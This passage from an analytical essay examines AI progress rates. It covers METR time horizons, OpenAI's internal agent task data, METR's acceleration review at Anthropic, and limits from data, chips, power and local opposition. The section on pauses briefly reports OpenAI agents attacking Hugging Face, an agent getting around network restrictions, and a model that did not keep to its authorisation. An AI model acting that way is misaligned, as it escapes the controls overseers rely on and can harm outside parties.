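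Suppose a model solves 60% of the tasks that take about 16 hours, and the suite contains nothing much longer. Finding the 50% point then means extending METR's curve past the data. With the slope implied by Opus 4.5's 50% and 80% horizons, that point is about 32 hours. If the model solved 65%, it would be about 46 hours. Among 31 tasks, the difference between 60% and 65% is one or two successes.

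This problem was visible by February 2026, when METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, twice the previous leader's, but with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of those months was real or a statistical artefact. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

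Noise of this kind could hide a slowdown as easily as it could create an apparent acceleration. It matters much less over longer periods. The interval for GPT-4 on the expanded suite is 1.6 to 6.9 minutes, and for Opus 4.5, released 32 months later, it is 170 to 729 minutes. Even from the top of GPT-4's interval to the bottom of Opus 4.5's, the increase is about 25-fold.

### Longer tasks and harder judgements

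On 20 November 2026 METR published a replacement for its stretched time-horizon chart. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models on work related to AI research. The update added tasks estimated to take humans much longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

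Time horizons continued to grow on tasks with checkable answers. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

Early in 2026, a METR staff member calculated in *i underestimated ai capabilities again* that the trend from 2019 to 2025 would bring the 50% horizon to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. A working week is about twice that. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, estimated growth after 2024 at about tenfold a year and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute. A doubling time of 3.6 months is still tenfold a year, so the predicted slowdown had not appeared by November, though the forecast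 also allows for it in 2027. The comparison is rough because the new long tasks depend on estimated human times and differ from the tasks behind the older trend.

Models did much worse where success is hard to check. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. Newsroom America nonetheless reports that METR's rating of models on evaluation design rose from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5. If both statements are true, the bar must be lower than actual usefulness.

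This is some evidence of progress on judgement, but two ratings a year apart can't establish a rate. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. METR had already begun to move in this direction in September, when it tested Opus 5.5 before its release on five tasks, one of which used a collection of rated conceptual arguments (METR, 2026).

Another of the five was a low-budget version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR has also used the competition to try out a measure in dollars, the "expenditure horizon". This is the budget at which a person and an AI agent would achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more for the money on smaller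 budgets, and the person does on larger ones.

METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, mostly on ideas that fail. It then gave six models up to $10,000 per run to improve on a record from March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The highest expenditure horizon was around $3,300. Newer models did better than older ones, but only slightly, and on a single task. The measure records how much a model improved something, so it won't stop working as soon as models can pass every task.

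### Objections about the level, and objections about the pace

Many of the criticisms of METR's chart are good reasons to doubt that a model can do what its time horizon suggests, but fewer are reasons to doubt how quickly the horizon is growing.

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that METR's tasks are contrived. A program can score all of them, none involves working with or against other agents, few require the model to use a scarce resource sparingly, and few penalise mistakes. Witkin takes this list from METR's own paper. METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than paid work and that models do worse on messier ones. It compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project, since an experienced employee would often need less time. METR found similar exponential growth in time horizons in other fields, but the horizons themselves differed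 greatly in length.

Results on artificial tasks would overstate the pace of progress if models were improving faster on those tasks than on ordinary work. Naam argues that they are, based on company data that need separate treatment.

Witkin also objects that the human times come from a small, biased sample of people close to METR. If those people were all twice as slow as a typical professional, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be unchanged. The trend would be wrong only if the error grew with the length of the task. It might, because METR relies most on estimated times for the longest tasks, which it now uses to measure the newest models. If those estimates are twice as high as they should be, they account for one of the recent doublings. The human times for hard tasks could also be too short, because METR averages only successful attempts,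 and the people who gave up might have needed the longest.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus mainly objects to the 50% success threshold, because a system that fails half the time is not reliable. He points out that the 80% version of the chart has the same general shape but much shorter times. The gap would be larger at higher thresholds. If Opus 4.5's curve kept its shape, its horizon would be about two minutes at 95% success and seven seconds at 99%.

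METR replies that it can't measure such horizons properly. Doing so would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones would ruin the result. Even a perfect model would score below 99% if 2% of the tasks were faulty. METR expects growth at higher reliability to resemble growth at 50%, because the trends at 50% and 80% are very similar. That expectation is reasonable for the long-run trend but less safe for any one model. Opus 4.5, for example, set a record at 50%, but its 80% horizon was about the same as older models'.

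METR's suite also has faulty tasks, though they are a smaller concern than in FrontierMath. When METR expanded the suite, it removed 15 tasks and revised 53, in many cases because the instructions were confusing, the scoring contained errors or a model could easily cheat. METR keeps some tasks private and requires companies that run open models for it to retain no data, which lowers the risk that models are trained on the tasks.

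Marcus also thinks much of the recent gain comes from code interpreters, verification and better harnesses rather than from larger models. The two ARC-AGI-3 scores show how much a harness can matter, but METR's tests suggest that it matters less for time horizons. When METR switched evaluation systems, GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. On the second system alone, the horizon still rose from 6 minutes for GPT-4o to 270 for Opus 4.5. This shows that a change of harness did not produce most of the growth. However, both systems gave models tools, so some of the growth could come from models learning to use tools well.

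If Marcus is right about the tools, capability is still rising as fast as the chart shows, but for a different reason. That would matter a great deal to whether scaling has limits, though it would tell us little about whether progress has slowed. He adds that Mythos was close to trend on the Epoch index, which is a fair argument against both panic and the claim of a slowdown.

### Pauses and a missing release

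Charts of this kind usually place each model at its release date, so they can flatten when a company pauses training or withholds a model. After OpenAI's agents attacked the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. In September, an agent in a training run got around network restrictions, and OpenAI paused other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters then cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

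At 15 points a year, a two-week pause would hold the Epoch index back by about 0.6 points, too little to notice. A cancelled release would be easier to notice. If it meant that OpenAI's next model arrived two months later, a chart of the company's public models would show no progress for those two months and then a jump, even if its researchers kept improving their unreleased models.

*AI #196* notes that OpenAI had already released GPT-6.2 Astra and its companion Sol 6.2 by late November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 lead the Epoch index, though neither met the standard that Epoch sets for its own employees. Despite Astra's lead on the index, Zvi writes in *AI #197* that it gained intelligence but became less useful in many respects.

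Competitors' releases can also hide one company's pause on a chart that tracks the best model from any company. On another composite measure, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. A deliberate slowdown would flatten such a chart only if the leading companies paused together, or if the company that paused was so far ahead that no other could pass its last release.

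## The pace of progress on real work inside AI companies

Benchmarks favour tidy tasks, so AI companies' records of what their own agents finish are a useful check on benchmark trends. OpenAI has published the most detailed records. Google has released some similar figures, and Anthropic has released fewer but let METR examine its internal data.

### What OpenAI's agents finish without help

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) reported how often coding agents succeeded at research tasks given to them by the company's staff. From March to October, the share of tasks that agents completed without help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

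OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), an earlier report with the same main title, describes how the company measured success up to July. An AI agent classified each task's outcome and recorded whether a person had intervened. A task's length was the estimated time a person would need to do it. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

Both the estimates and the exclusions could bias the results. METR times people on many of its benchmark tasks, but OpenAI can assign a task a length without anyone doing it by hand. If the uncertain cases are mostly failures, leaving them out inflates the success rate. Suppose a fifth of tasks have no clear outcome and agents succeed at 46% of the rest. If all the unclear ones had failed, the true rate would be 37%. This is a realistic worry, because TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research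 tasks* reports that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct.

Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. The figures below are OpenAI's, though *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) is the source for those on technical questions and environments.

| Kind of task | Completed without help |
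|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models | 25% |

### Researchers change what they delegate

Researchers choose which tasks to give the agents in OpenAI's data, and their choices change over time. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), OpenAI warned that these changes may explain part of the improvement.

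Suppose agents always succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of coding tasks. If monitoring makes up 10% of the tasks in March and 40% in October, the overall success rate rises from 30% to 47%, even though the agents have not improved. Something like this may have happened. Between January and August, according to OpenAI's September report, use of agents grew notably for monitoring and technical help, the two kinds of work with the highest success rates in the table.

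The bias can also run the other way. As agents improve, researchers give them harder problems, and failures on those problems lower the average. OpenAI reported that researchers were increasingly delegating longer and higher-level tasks. Sorting tasks by length removes some of this effect, but tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty.

OpenAI could test for both effects by saving a sample of the tasks from March and running October's agents on them. Without such a test, the size of the improvement is uncertain. Some improvement is likely, though, because success rose steeply in both length groups and OpenAI's models made large gains on benchmarks in those months.

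Other internal records from OpenAI support the same conclusion. Researchers now post fewer requests for technical help in one of the main internal channels, and one team has stopped holding sessions to help colleagues with their experiments. In a small internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the latest internal model to having both a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. Experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, though OpenAI notes that its computing capacity had grown too.

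### How Naam builds his ratios

Naam, who accepts that the agents are impressive, bases his case against the benchmark extrapolations on a comparison at 80% success.

METR has no reliable public time horizon for many recent models, so the benchmark side of the comparison is also an estimate. In a September essay, Naam estimated horizons of about 4 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol and 11 hours for GPT-6 Astra, using Epoch AI's rule of thumb that METR's horizon roughly doubles with every five-point gain on Epoch's capability index.

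In OpenAI's task data, by contrast, agents completed tasks without intervention only 86% of the time even when the work would take a person less than 15 minutes. Naam put the 80% horizon, the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time, at roughly 15 minutes. The 4-hour benchmark estimate was 16 times as long. AI 2027, a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which AI soon automates its own development, had predicted about 11 hours for July 2026, or 44 times as long as Naam's estimate.

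In November, Naam repeated the comparison with newer figures from OpenAI and with figures from Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon.

| Estimate at 80% success | Multiple of OpenAI's horizon | Multiple of Google's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| From the index scores of matching models | 33 | 41 |
| From the AI 2027 scenario | 111 | 114 |
| From the best index score on 1 September | 133 | 177 |

The last row corresponds to a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours, which implies about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

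The ratios depend heavily on the choice of benchmark estimate. Using the best score on 1 September instead of the matching models' scores makes the gap with OpenAI four times as large. METR's direct estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, which needs no conversion, was about three hours at 80% success, or 15 times the 12 minutes implied for OpenAI. This compares one company's model with another company's work, but it suggests that the gap is real, though the evidence doesn't show whether it is 15-fold or 100-fold.

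Part of the gap is to be expected. Lee points out that real workplace tasks are often tied to other tasks, that goals can change partway through, and that people may disagree about whether the work was done well.

### Is the gap widening?

Naam cites the slow growth of OpenAI's 80% horizon between June and October as evidence that the gap is widening. OpenAI's headline figures seem to suggest otherwise, since success on the longer tasks more than doubled between March and October.

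A rough calculation shows that both can be true. The curve METR uses to convert success rates into horizons also gives horizons for OpenAI's tasks, if the two groups are treated as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours (the geometric midpoints of their ranges).

| Horizon on OpenAI's tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 15 minutes |
| 80% success | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

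The 50% horizon grew about 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling roughly every five months. The 80% horizon barely grew, and rounding in the published percentages could account for all of that growth. The 80% estimates are weak because they extend the curve to tasks much shorter than those it was fitted to, but the October figure is close to Naam's.

The agents became much better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. The change would have seemed large to someone willing to check the results and discard half of them, but small to someone who needed the work to be correct four times out of five.

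The 50% horizon also supports Naam's claim of a widening gap, though the gap widens more slowly. A doubling every five months multiplies the horizon by about 5 in a year, while the 3.6-month doubling reported for METR's newer tasks multiplies it by 10. At those rates, the gap would double each year even though both horizons were growing quickly.

### Three objections to the comparison

Naam lists three objections that others have raised, one of which is that the Epoch index might not be the ideal measure. That is a good reason to distrust the larger ratios, because any error in the index or the five-point rule carries over into them. It is a weaker objection to the 15-fold gap, which depends on neither.

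Another possibility is that Anthropic might be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, in which case those two companies' data would understate what the best models can do. Naam complains that Anthropic has not published data as detailed as OpenAI's. In September he pointed to a graph from Anthropic in which its models collaborated on or led more than 90% of research and development tasks but completed none autonomously. That counts against a very large lead, although Anthropic may have used a stricter standard for autonomy than OpenAI did.

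The remaining objection is that some requests in real work may be impossible, because they depend on a file that no longer exists or an experiment that could never have worked. A modest number of these can shorten an 80% horizon considerably, as faulty questions in a benchmark can.

OpenAI's data limit how much this could explain. Agents succeeded at 86% of the shortest tasks, so at most 14% of those were impossible. If 14% of the longer tasks were also impossible, the October horizon in the calculation above would be about half an hour on the possible tasks. That would halve Naam's ratios but still leave a wide gap.

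### METR's measurements at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic looks at how fast the company's models are improving compared with its own past. Anthropic's version of the Epoch index shows a 1.9-fold acceleration since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall judgement, quoted by thezvi, is that capabilities on well-specified tasks are improving about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. A year would bring just under 16 months of progress at the old pace if the figure were 1.3, and three years if it were 3.

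The researchers had much better evidence than outsiders usually get. Anthropic showed them benchmark scores for unreleased models, past measurements of algorithmic efficiency, and figures for training compute, and arranged about 15 interviews with important staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the data covered three unreleased models whose training had finished between July and October.

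Readers can check little of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that revealing what drove the acceleration would give away commercial secrets and help other developers go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

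The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement, and there are some reasons to give it weight. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration. Infobae reports that METR also treated the most dramatic figures it received as very weak evidence. These came from informal polls, in which staff using the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in its February risk report, partly because the sample was small and people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

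The cause of the acceleration is less certain than the acceleration itself. METR thinks factors other than AI's help with research probably played a large role in late 2025. Even if AI's help now accounts for 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 times the earlier pace, Anthropic would still be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before without that help.

### Anthropic's lower estimates

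Anthropic's published estimates are lower than a doubling. According to thezvi, the company estimated that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.5 or more in its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, and by about 1.7 in the card for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's estimate of 1.9 is higher than the Haiku figure because METR included newer unreleased models. Both of Anthropic's figures are within METR's confidence interval, so the estimates do not conflict much.

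The difference matters under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities. Naam says Anthropic expects to soon reach a threshold at which AI doubles its pace of progress. Based on the assessment and the policy, Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the company has already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The estimates of 1.7 and 1.9 have overlapping margins of error, so they can't settle whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

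METR reviewed public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration at the time, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. McCandlish said in November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

### Faster research with unreliable agents

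An agent that often fails can still speed up research if a person supervises it. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours. She gives it to an agent, spends 20 minutes on instructions and checking, and does the whole task herself if the agent fails. On average, she saves about 12% of her time if the agent succeeds 23% of the time, and about 35% if it succeeds 46% of the time. She saves more if she runs several agents at once or can reuse part of a failed attempt.

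METR found that, according to Anthropic staff, AI accelerated research mainly by assisting people and much less by working alone. OpenAI similarly said in September that it had built an "automated research intern" that could, under human direction, carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In the preceding six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

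Large gains for individual researchers can also produce much smaller gains for a company. If AI made half of the work 12 times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the work as a whole would go only about 1.8 times as fast. The unchanged half would include waiting for experiments to run and deciding which are worth running. OpenAI's pre-training researchers credited people with every core idea behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they described developing some ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent, and one said the agent had identified key insights.

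Evidence of a near-doubling in the pace of progress still comes only from Anthropic. OpenAI's internal capability index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch's has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. That is a difference of about a sixth, far less than a doubling, though the comparison is loose because the indices combine different benchmarks. Google DeepMind's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), concluded that Google's AI research had not accelerated significantly from end to end, although AI was automating some parts of the work. Anthropic may have gained more from AI than its rivals, or the companies may be measuring different things.

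METR argued in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) that its trend would lead to agents capable of much longer tasks within a decade even if its absolute measurements were off by a factor of 10. If Naam's 33-fold gap stayed constant, real work would trail the benchmarks by about five doublings, or roughly a year and a half at their recent pace. This is reassuring only if the gap stops widening, and OpenAI's horizon at 80% success has barely begun to rise with the benchmarks.

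## Whether training data, chips or electricity will run out

Companies that try to close that gap by training larger models will need more text, chips and electricity. The web holds a limited amount of text, and people add to it slowly. Companies can build more chip factories and power stations, but that takes years.

### The stock of public text

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, made the best-known estimate of how much text there is, and later updated it to 2024. They used Google's index to judge the size of the searchable web, which they put at about 250 billion pages. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes, so the total is roughly

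250 billion × 7,000 ÷ 4 ≈ 440 trillion tokens

Allowing for uncertainty in each number gives a median estimate of 510 trillion, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

They then adjusted the stock for quality and repeated use. Only 10% to 40% of web text, after removing duplicates, is worth training on, but a developer can train on the same text several times, which they treated as multiplying the stock by three to five. The two adjustments nearly cancel out, leaving the equivalent of about 400 trillion tokens.

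The largest training sets in 2024 had around 10 trillion tokens, and training sets had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, they would grow 40-fold in a little over four years, so the median estimate is that developers will use up the stock of text in 2028. Because the size of the stock and the growth rate are uncertain, the estimate ranges from 2026 to 2032. Four times as much text would delay the date by only about a year and a half.

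### Training sets since the forecast

At first, training sets grew as predicted. In Epoch AI's list of models, the training sets of the largest open models grew 2.4-fold in a year, from 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3 in April 2024 to 36 trillion for Qwen3. Another year at that pace would have brought them to about 86 trillion.

The training sets that developers described in 2026 are much smaller. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) gives a figure of 17 trillion tokens, *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) 20.7 trillion, *K2-Horizon* (2026) up to 22 trillion, and *DeepSeek-V4* more than 32 trillion.

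OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b may be an exception. Epoch lists it at 150 trillion tokens, but OpenAI has said only that it trained the model on trillions of tokens. Epoch may have calculated its figure from its estimate of the training compute, since dividing that estimate by six operations for each of the roughly 5 billion parameters the model uses per token gives about the same number. If so, the figure may include repeated text and reinforcement learning.

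These models don't show whether the leading companies have followed the trend, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't publish the sizes of their training sets. Smaller developers may also have stopped at 20 trillion tokens because they lacked chips.

Still, good text seems to be getting scarce for anyone who relies on public archives. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that Common Crawl contains 130 trillion tokens. If 10% to 40% of those are usable, that leaves 13 to 52 trillion, about as many as in the largest published training sets. According to Constantin, the Stanford panel also concluded that new, high-quality data for scaling is running short.

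### Training on the same text again

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* measured how much repetition helps, using more than 400 training runs. Its formula is

D′ = U + 15U(1 − e^(−R/15))

U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of times the model sees them again after the first pass, and D′ is the amount of fresh text that would have been equally useful. Four passes over the same text are as useful as one pass over 3.7 times as much fresh text, and 16 passes are as useful as one pass over 10.5 times as much. The limit is 16 times as much, however many passes the model makes. In the largest test, a model with 8.7 billion parameters trained four times on 44 billion tokens had a loss only 0.5% higher than that of a model trained once on 178 billion.

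Newer results are less encouraging. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) directly compared training runs on repeated text with runs on new text. A second pass was worth 87% to 102% as much as new text. But with about 20 training tokens per parameter, the average value of repeated text fell to half that of new text after four or five passes, whereas the earlier formula gives nearly 90% after five.

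For a fixed amount of text, larger models also benefited from fewer repetitions. The best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. Too much repetition left some models worse than a single pass would have. These models are tiny by current standards, so the numbers may not apply to larger ones, but a developer can't assume that a very large model will benefit from dozens of passes.

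Developers can also use more compute to get more out of the text they have. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) combined repetition with regularisation, which discourages a model from memorising its training text, and averaged the predictions of several separately trained models. The researchers estimated that, with unlimited compute, this would match their baseline with about a fifth of the data. They trained on only 200 million tokens, though their fitted curves suggest the advantage would persist with more. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) reports further gains from a similar approach. However, *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) warns that the best possible training run can need too many sequential steps to finish in a practical time.

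### Text written by models

Synthetic data, meaning text that models generate, already makes up much of some training sets. K2-Horizon was trained on about 10 trillion synthetic tokens. The data company DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion for Trinity Large, about 6.5 trillion of them by rephrasing web pages.

Rephrasing varies the wording but adds few new facts, so it is partly another form of repetition. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports removing model-written text that added little information, and treats such text as hidden duplication. The K2-Horizon team found that synthetic text easily falls into a few repetitive patterns at this scale, and named diversity as the main constraint.

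A more serious worry is model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models get steadily worse. Shumailov and colleagues tested this in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, published in Nature in 2024. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a replacement training set, trained the next model on that, and repeated this. Later models were worse at predicting real text. The ninth-generation model answered a prompt about medieval church architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

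Rare information disappears first. If a fact appears in one of every 1,000 sentences, a random sample of 1,000 sentences will miss it about 37% of the time. When that happens, a model trained only on that sample can't learn the fact.

The decline was much smaller when Shumailov and colleagues kept a tenth of the original text in each round. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) kept all the existing data and added each model's output to it. Small language models trained this way on children's stories did not collapse, whereas those trained only on the latest output got worse. For a simple linear model, the researchers proved that replacing the data makes the error grow in proportion to the number of rounds, while accumulating it keeps the error below about 1.64 times its initial value.

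Developers can avoid the worst form of model collapse by keeping their older archives, but new human text will get harder to find among AI output. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models alone were producing 100 billion words a day in 2024, or about 36 trillion a year.

### Tasks with checkable answers

In mathematics and programming, a developer can have a model generate many attempts at a problem and keep only the correct ones. Reinforcement learning uses the same kind of check, so it needs problems and a way to mark the answers rather than more web pages. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned to play chess and Go better than any person by playing against itself.

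This is the strongest reason to doubt that a shortage of text will stop progress, but it applies best to tasks whose answers are easy to check, and models are already improving fastest on those tasks.

Epoch AI's August 2024 study *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* estimated that generating enough good synthetic text for a model would take about as much compute as training it, roughly doubling the total compute. The estimate is speculative, as Epoch acknowledges, but it suggests that scarce text mainly makes progress more expensive. The limit is firm only for facts that nobody has recorded and nobody can work out, because a model can't learn those by rephrasing what it has already read.

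### What Epoch thought possible by 2030

The same study asked whether training compute could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. Epoch estimated the largest training run that each of four inputs would allow:

| Limiting factor | Largest training run in 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Electricity | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data, including images and video | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
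| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² |

Taking all four constraints together, Epoch concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's, would probably be feasible. It expected electricity to become the limit first, followed by chips.

Data could limit scaling sooner than that ranking suggests. A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP at 20 tokens per parameter needs about 800 trillion tokens, twice the effective stock of public text that Villalobos and colleagues estimated. Epoch's higher figures rely partly on images and video, and it is uncertain how much those would help a model reason.

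Latency comes closest to a hard limit on the size of training runs. Layers and batches of training text both have to be processed in sequence, so adding chips eventually stops making training faster. But even the low estimate of that limit is 15 times as large as the run Epoch expected for 2030, and different networks or larger batches could raise it.

In a later report, *AI in 2030*, Epoch still thought the trends could continue. It named shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons for a slowdown, along with regulation and a change in investor sentiment.

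### Chips and memory

Epoch AI expected the number of AI chips made each year to grow by 30% to 100% annually and each chip's performance to improve by 44% a year, so new computing capacity would grow 1.9- to 2.9-fold a year. According to its *AI scaling*, new capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so production has kept up with the forecast.

But the world's AI compute is growing only 2.5-fold a year, so a company can increase its training compute fourfold a year only by using a larger share of the world's chips each year or by moving chips from other work to training. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. If their use grew fourfold a year while the total grew 2.5-fold, they would need all of it within about three years. After that, their growth would have to slow to 2.5-fold a year, and a tenfold increase would take about two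 and a half years instead of 20 months.

That would be a slowdown but not a stop. The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* predicts a similar slowdown, with compute growing three to four times more slowly after 2027 to 2029. It also predicts that natural text will run out around the same time, which would make the slowdown worse.

The chips used for training are also needed to serve paying customers. Epoch found in May 2026 that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Better hardware and software helped capacity for running agents grow 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6-fold.

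The main bottlenecks in 2024 were high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data to AI processors, and the packaging that joins the memory to the processor. Suppliers had sold nearly all their output of high-bandwidth memory until 2026. Much of the growth in output came from factories that had been making ordinary memory, which left less ordinary memory for other buyers. In December 2025, Micron, one of the three main suppliers, announced that it would leave the consumer memory business to serve AI customers. A memory shortage raises prices and delays deliveries, but new factories can eventually relieve it.

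### Electricity and grid connections

Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 16,000 chips that needed 27 megawatts. Epoch expected the largest run of 2030 to need 5,000 times as much compute. But it also expected chips to become four times as efficient, less precise arithmetic to halve the energy needed, and training to last three times as long. The run would then need about 200 times as much power, or roughly 6 gigawatts. Epoch separately projected that the leading AI supercomputer would need 9 gigawatts by June 2030, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*.

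Construction has been fast so far. Epoch had thought sites of 1 to 5 gigawatts were likely by 2030. In September 2026 it ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data centre, at about 946 megawatts, just below that range. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that pace continued and chips became about 28% more efficient each year, as they have in the past, the largest site would reach 6 gigawatts in about two years.

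A company can also spread a training run across several sites. Epoch AI guessed that the best-supplied American company could gather about 8 gigawatts this way by 2030, assuming it used 80% of its AI capacity for the run. But Epoch later found that companies split their power roughly equally between training, experiments and inference. If only a third were available for the largest run, the company would have about 3 gigawatts, half of what the run needs.

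Epoch calculated that paying for new gas plants and their fuel would add about 40% to the cost of the chips by 2030. A company that can afford the chips could probably pay this too. A gas or solar plant takes less than two years to build, but in 2024 new American power plants waited an average of five years for a grid connection, and transmission lines took about ten years. A data centre with its own generators can avoid some of the wait. The main problem with electricity is therefore delay, though a long enough delay would make the fourfold yearly growth impossible.

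### Local opposition

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states decided 41 local measures on data centres. According to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), they chose new limits or requirements in 40. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that 77% of voters rejected data-centre development and citizens rather than officials had started more than half of the initiatives.

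Some of the measures are severe. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) describes a ten-year ban in Kansas on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. Many others are temporary or apply only above a set size, typically 25 megawatts. But a 25-megawatt cap would have excluded even the cluster that trained Llama 3.1, and a 6-gigawatt training run would need 240 sites of that size.

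Local bans have had little effect on construction so far. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that more than 300 bans have delayed only three projects, totalling 2.3 gigawatts, and forecasts that 38 gigawatts will come online by 2027. It gives no source for these figures, and 38 gigawatts looks optimistic because Epoch's 2024 study projected only about 30 gigawatts of American AI capacity by 2030. The article also says that large sites face delays and that OpenAI and Anthropic are looking for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts.

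Developers can move to places that welcome them, and state law often protects approved projects. According to National Law Review, approved sites with power should become more valuable. The votes will therefore probably raise rents as well as cause delays. Statewide limits would be harder to avoid. *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (FOX 2 Detroit, 2026) reports that Texas governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has called for an immediate moratorium on data centres.

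## Whether cost will cap growth

Even if companies can find enough text, chips and electricity, they still have to pay for them. The argument that cost will cap AI progress has four steps:

1. Past gains in capability came with several times more compute each year.
2. Chips improve more slowly, so each year a dollar buys only somewhat more compute.
3. Spending therefore has to rise steeply to keep progress going.
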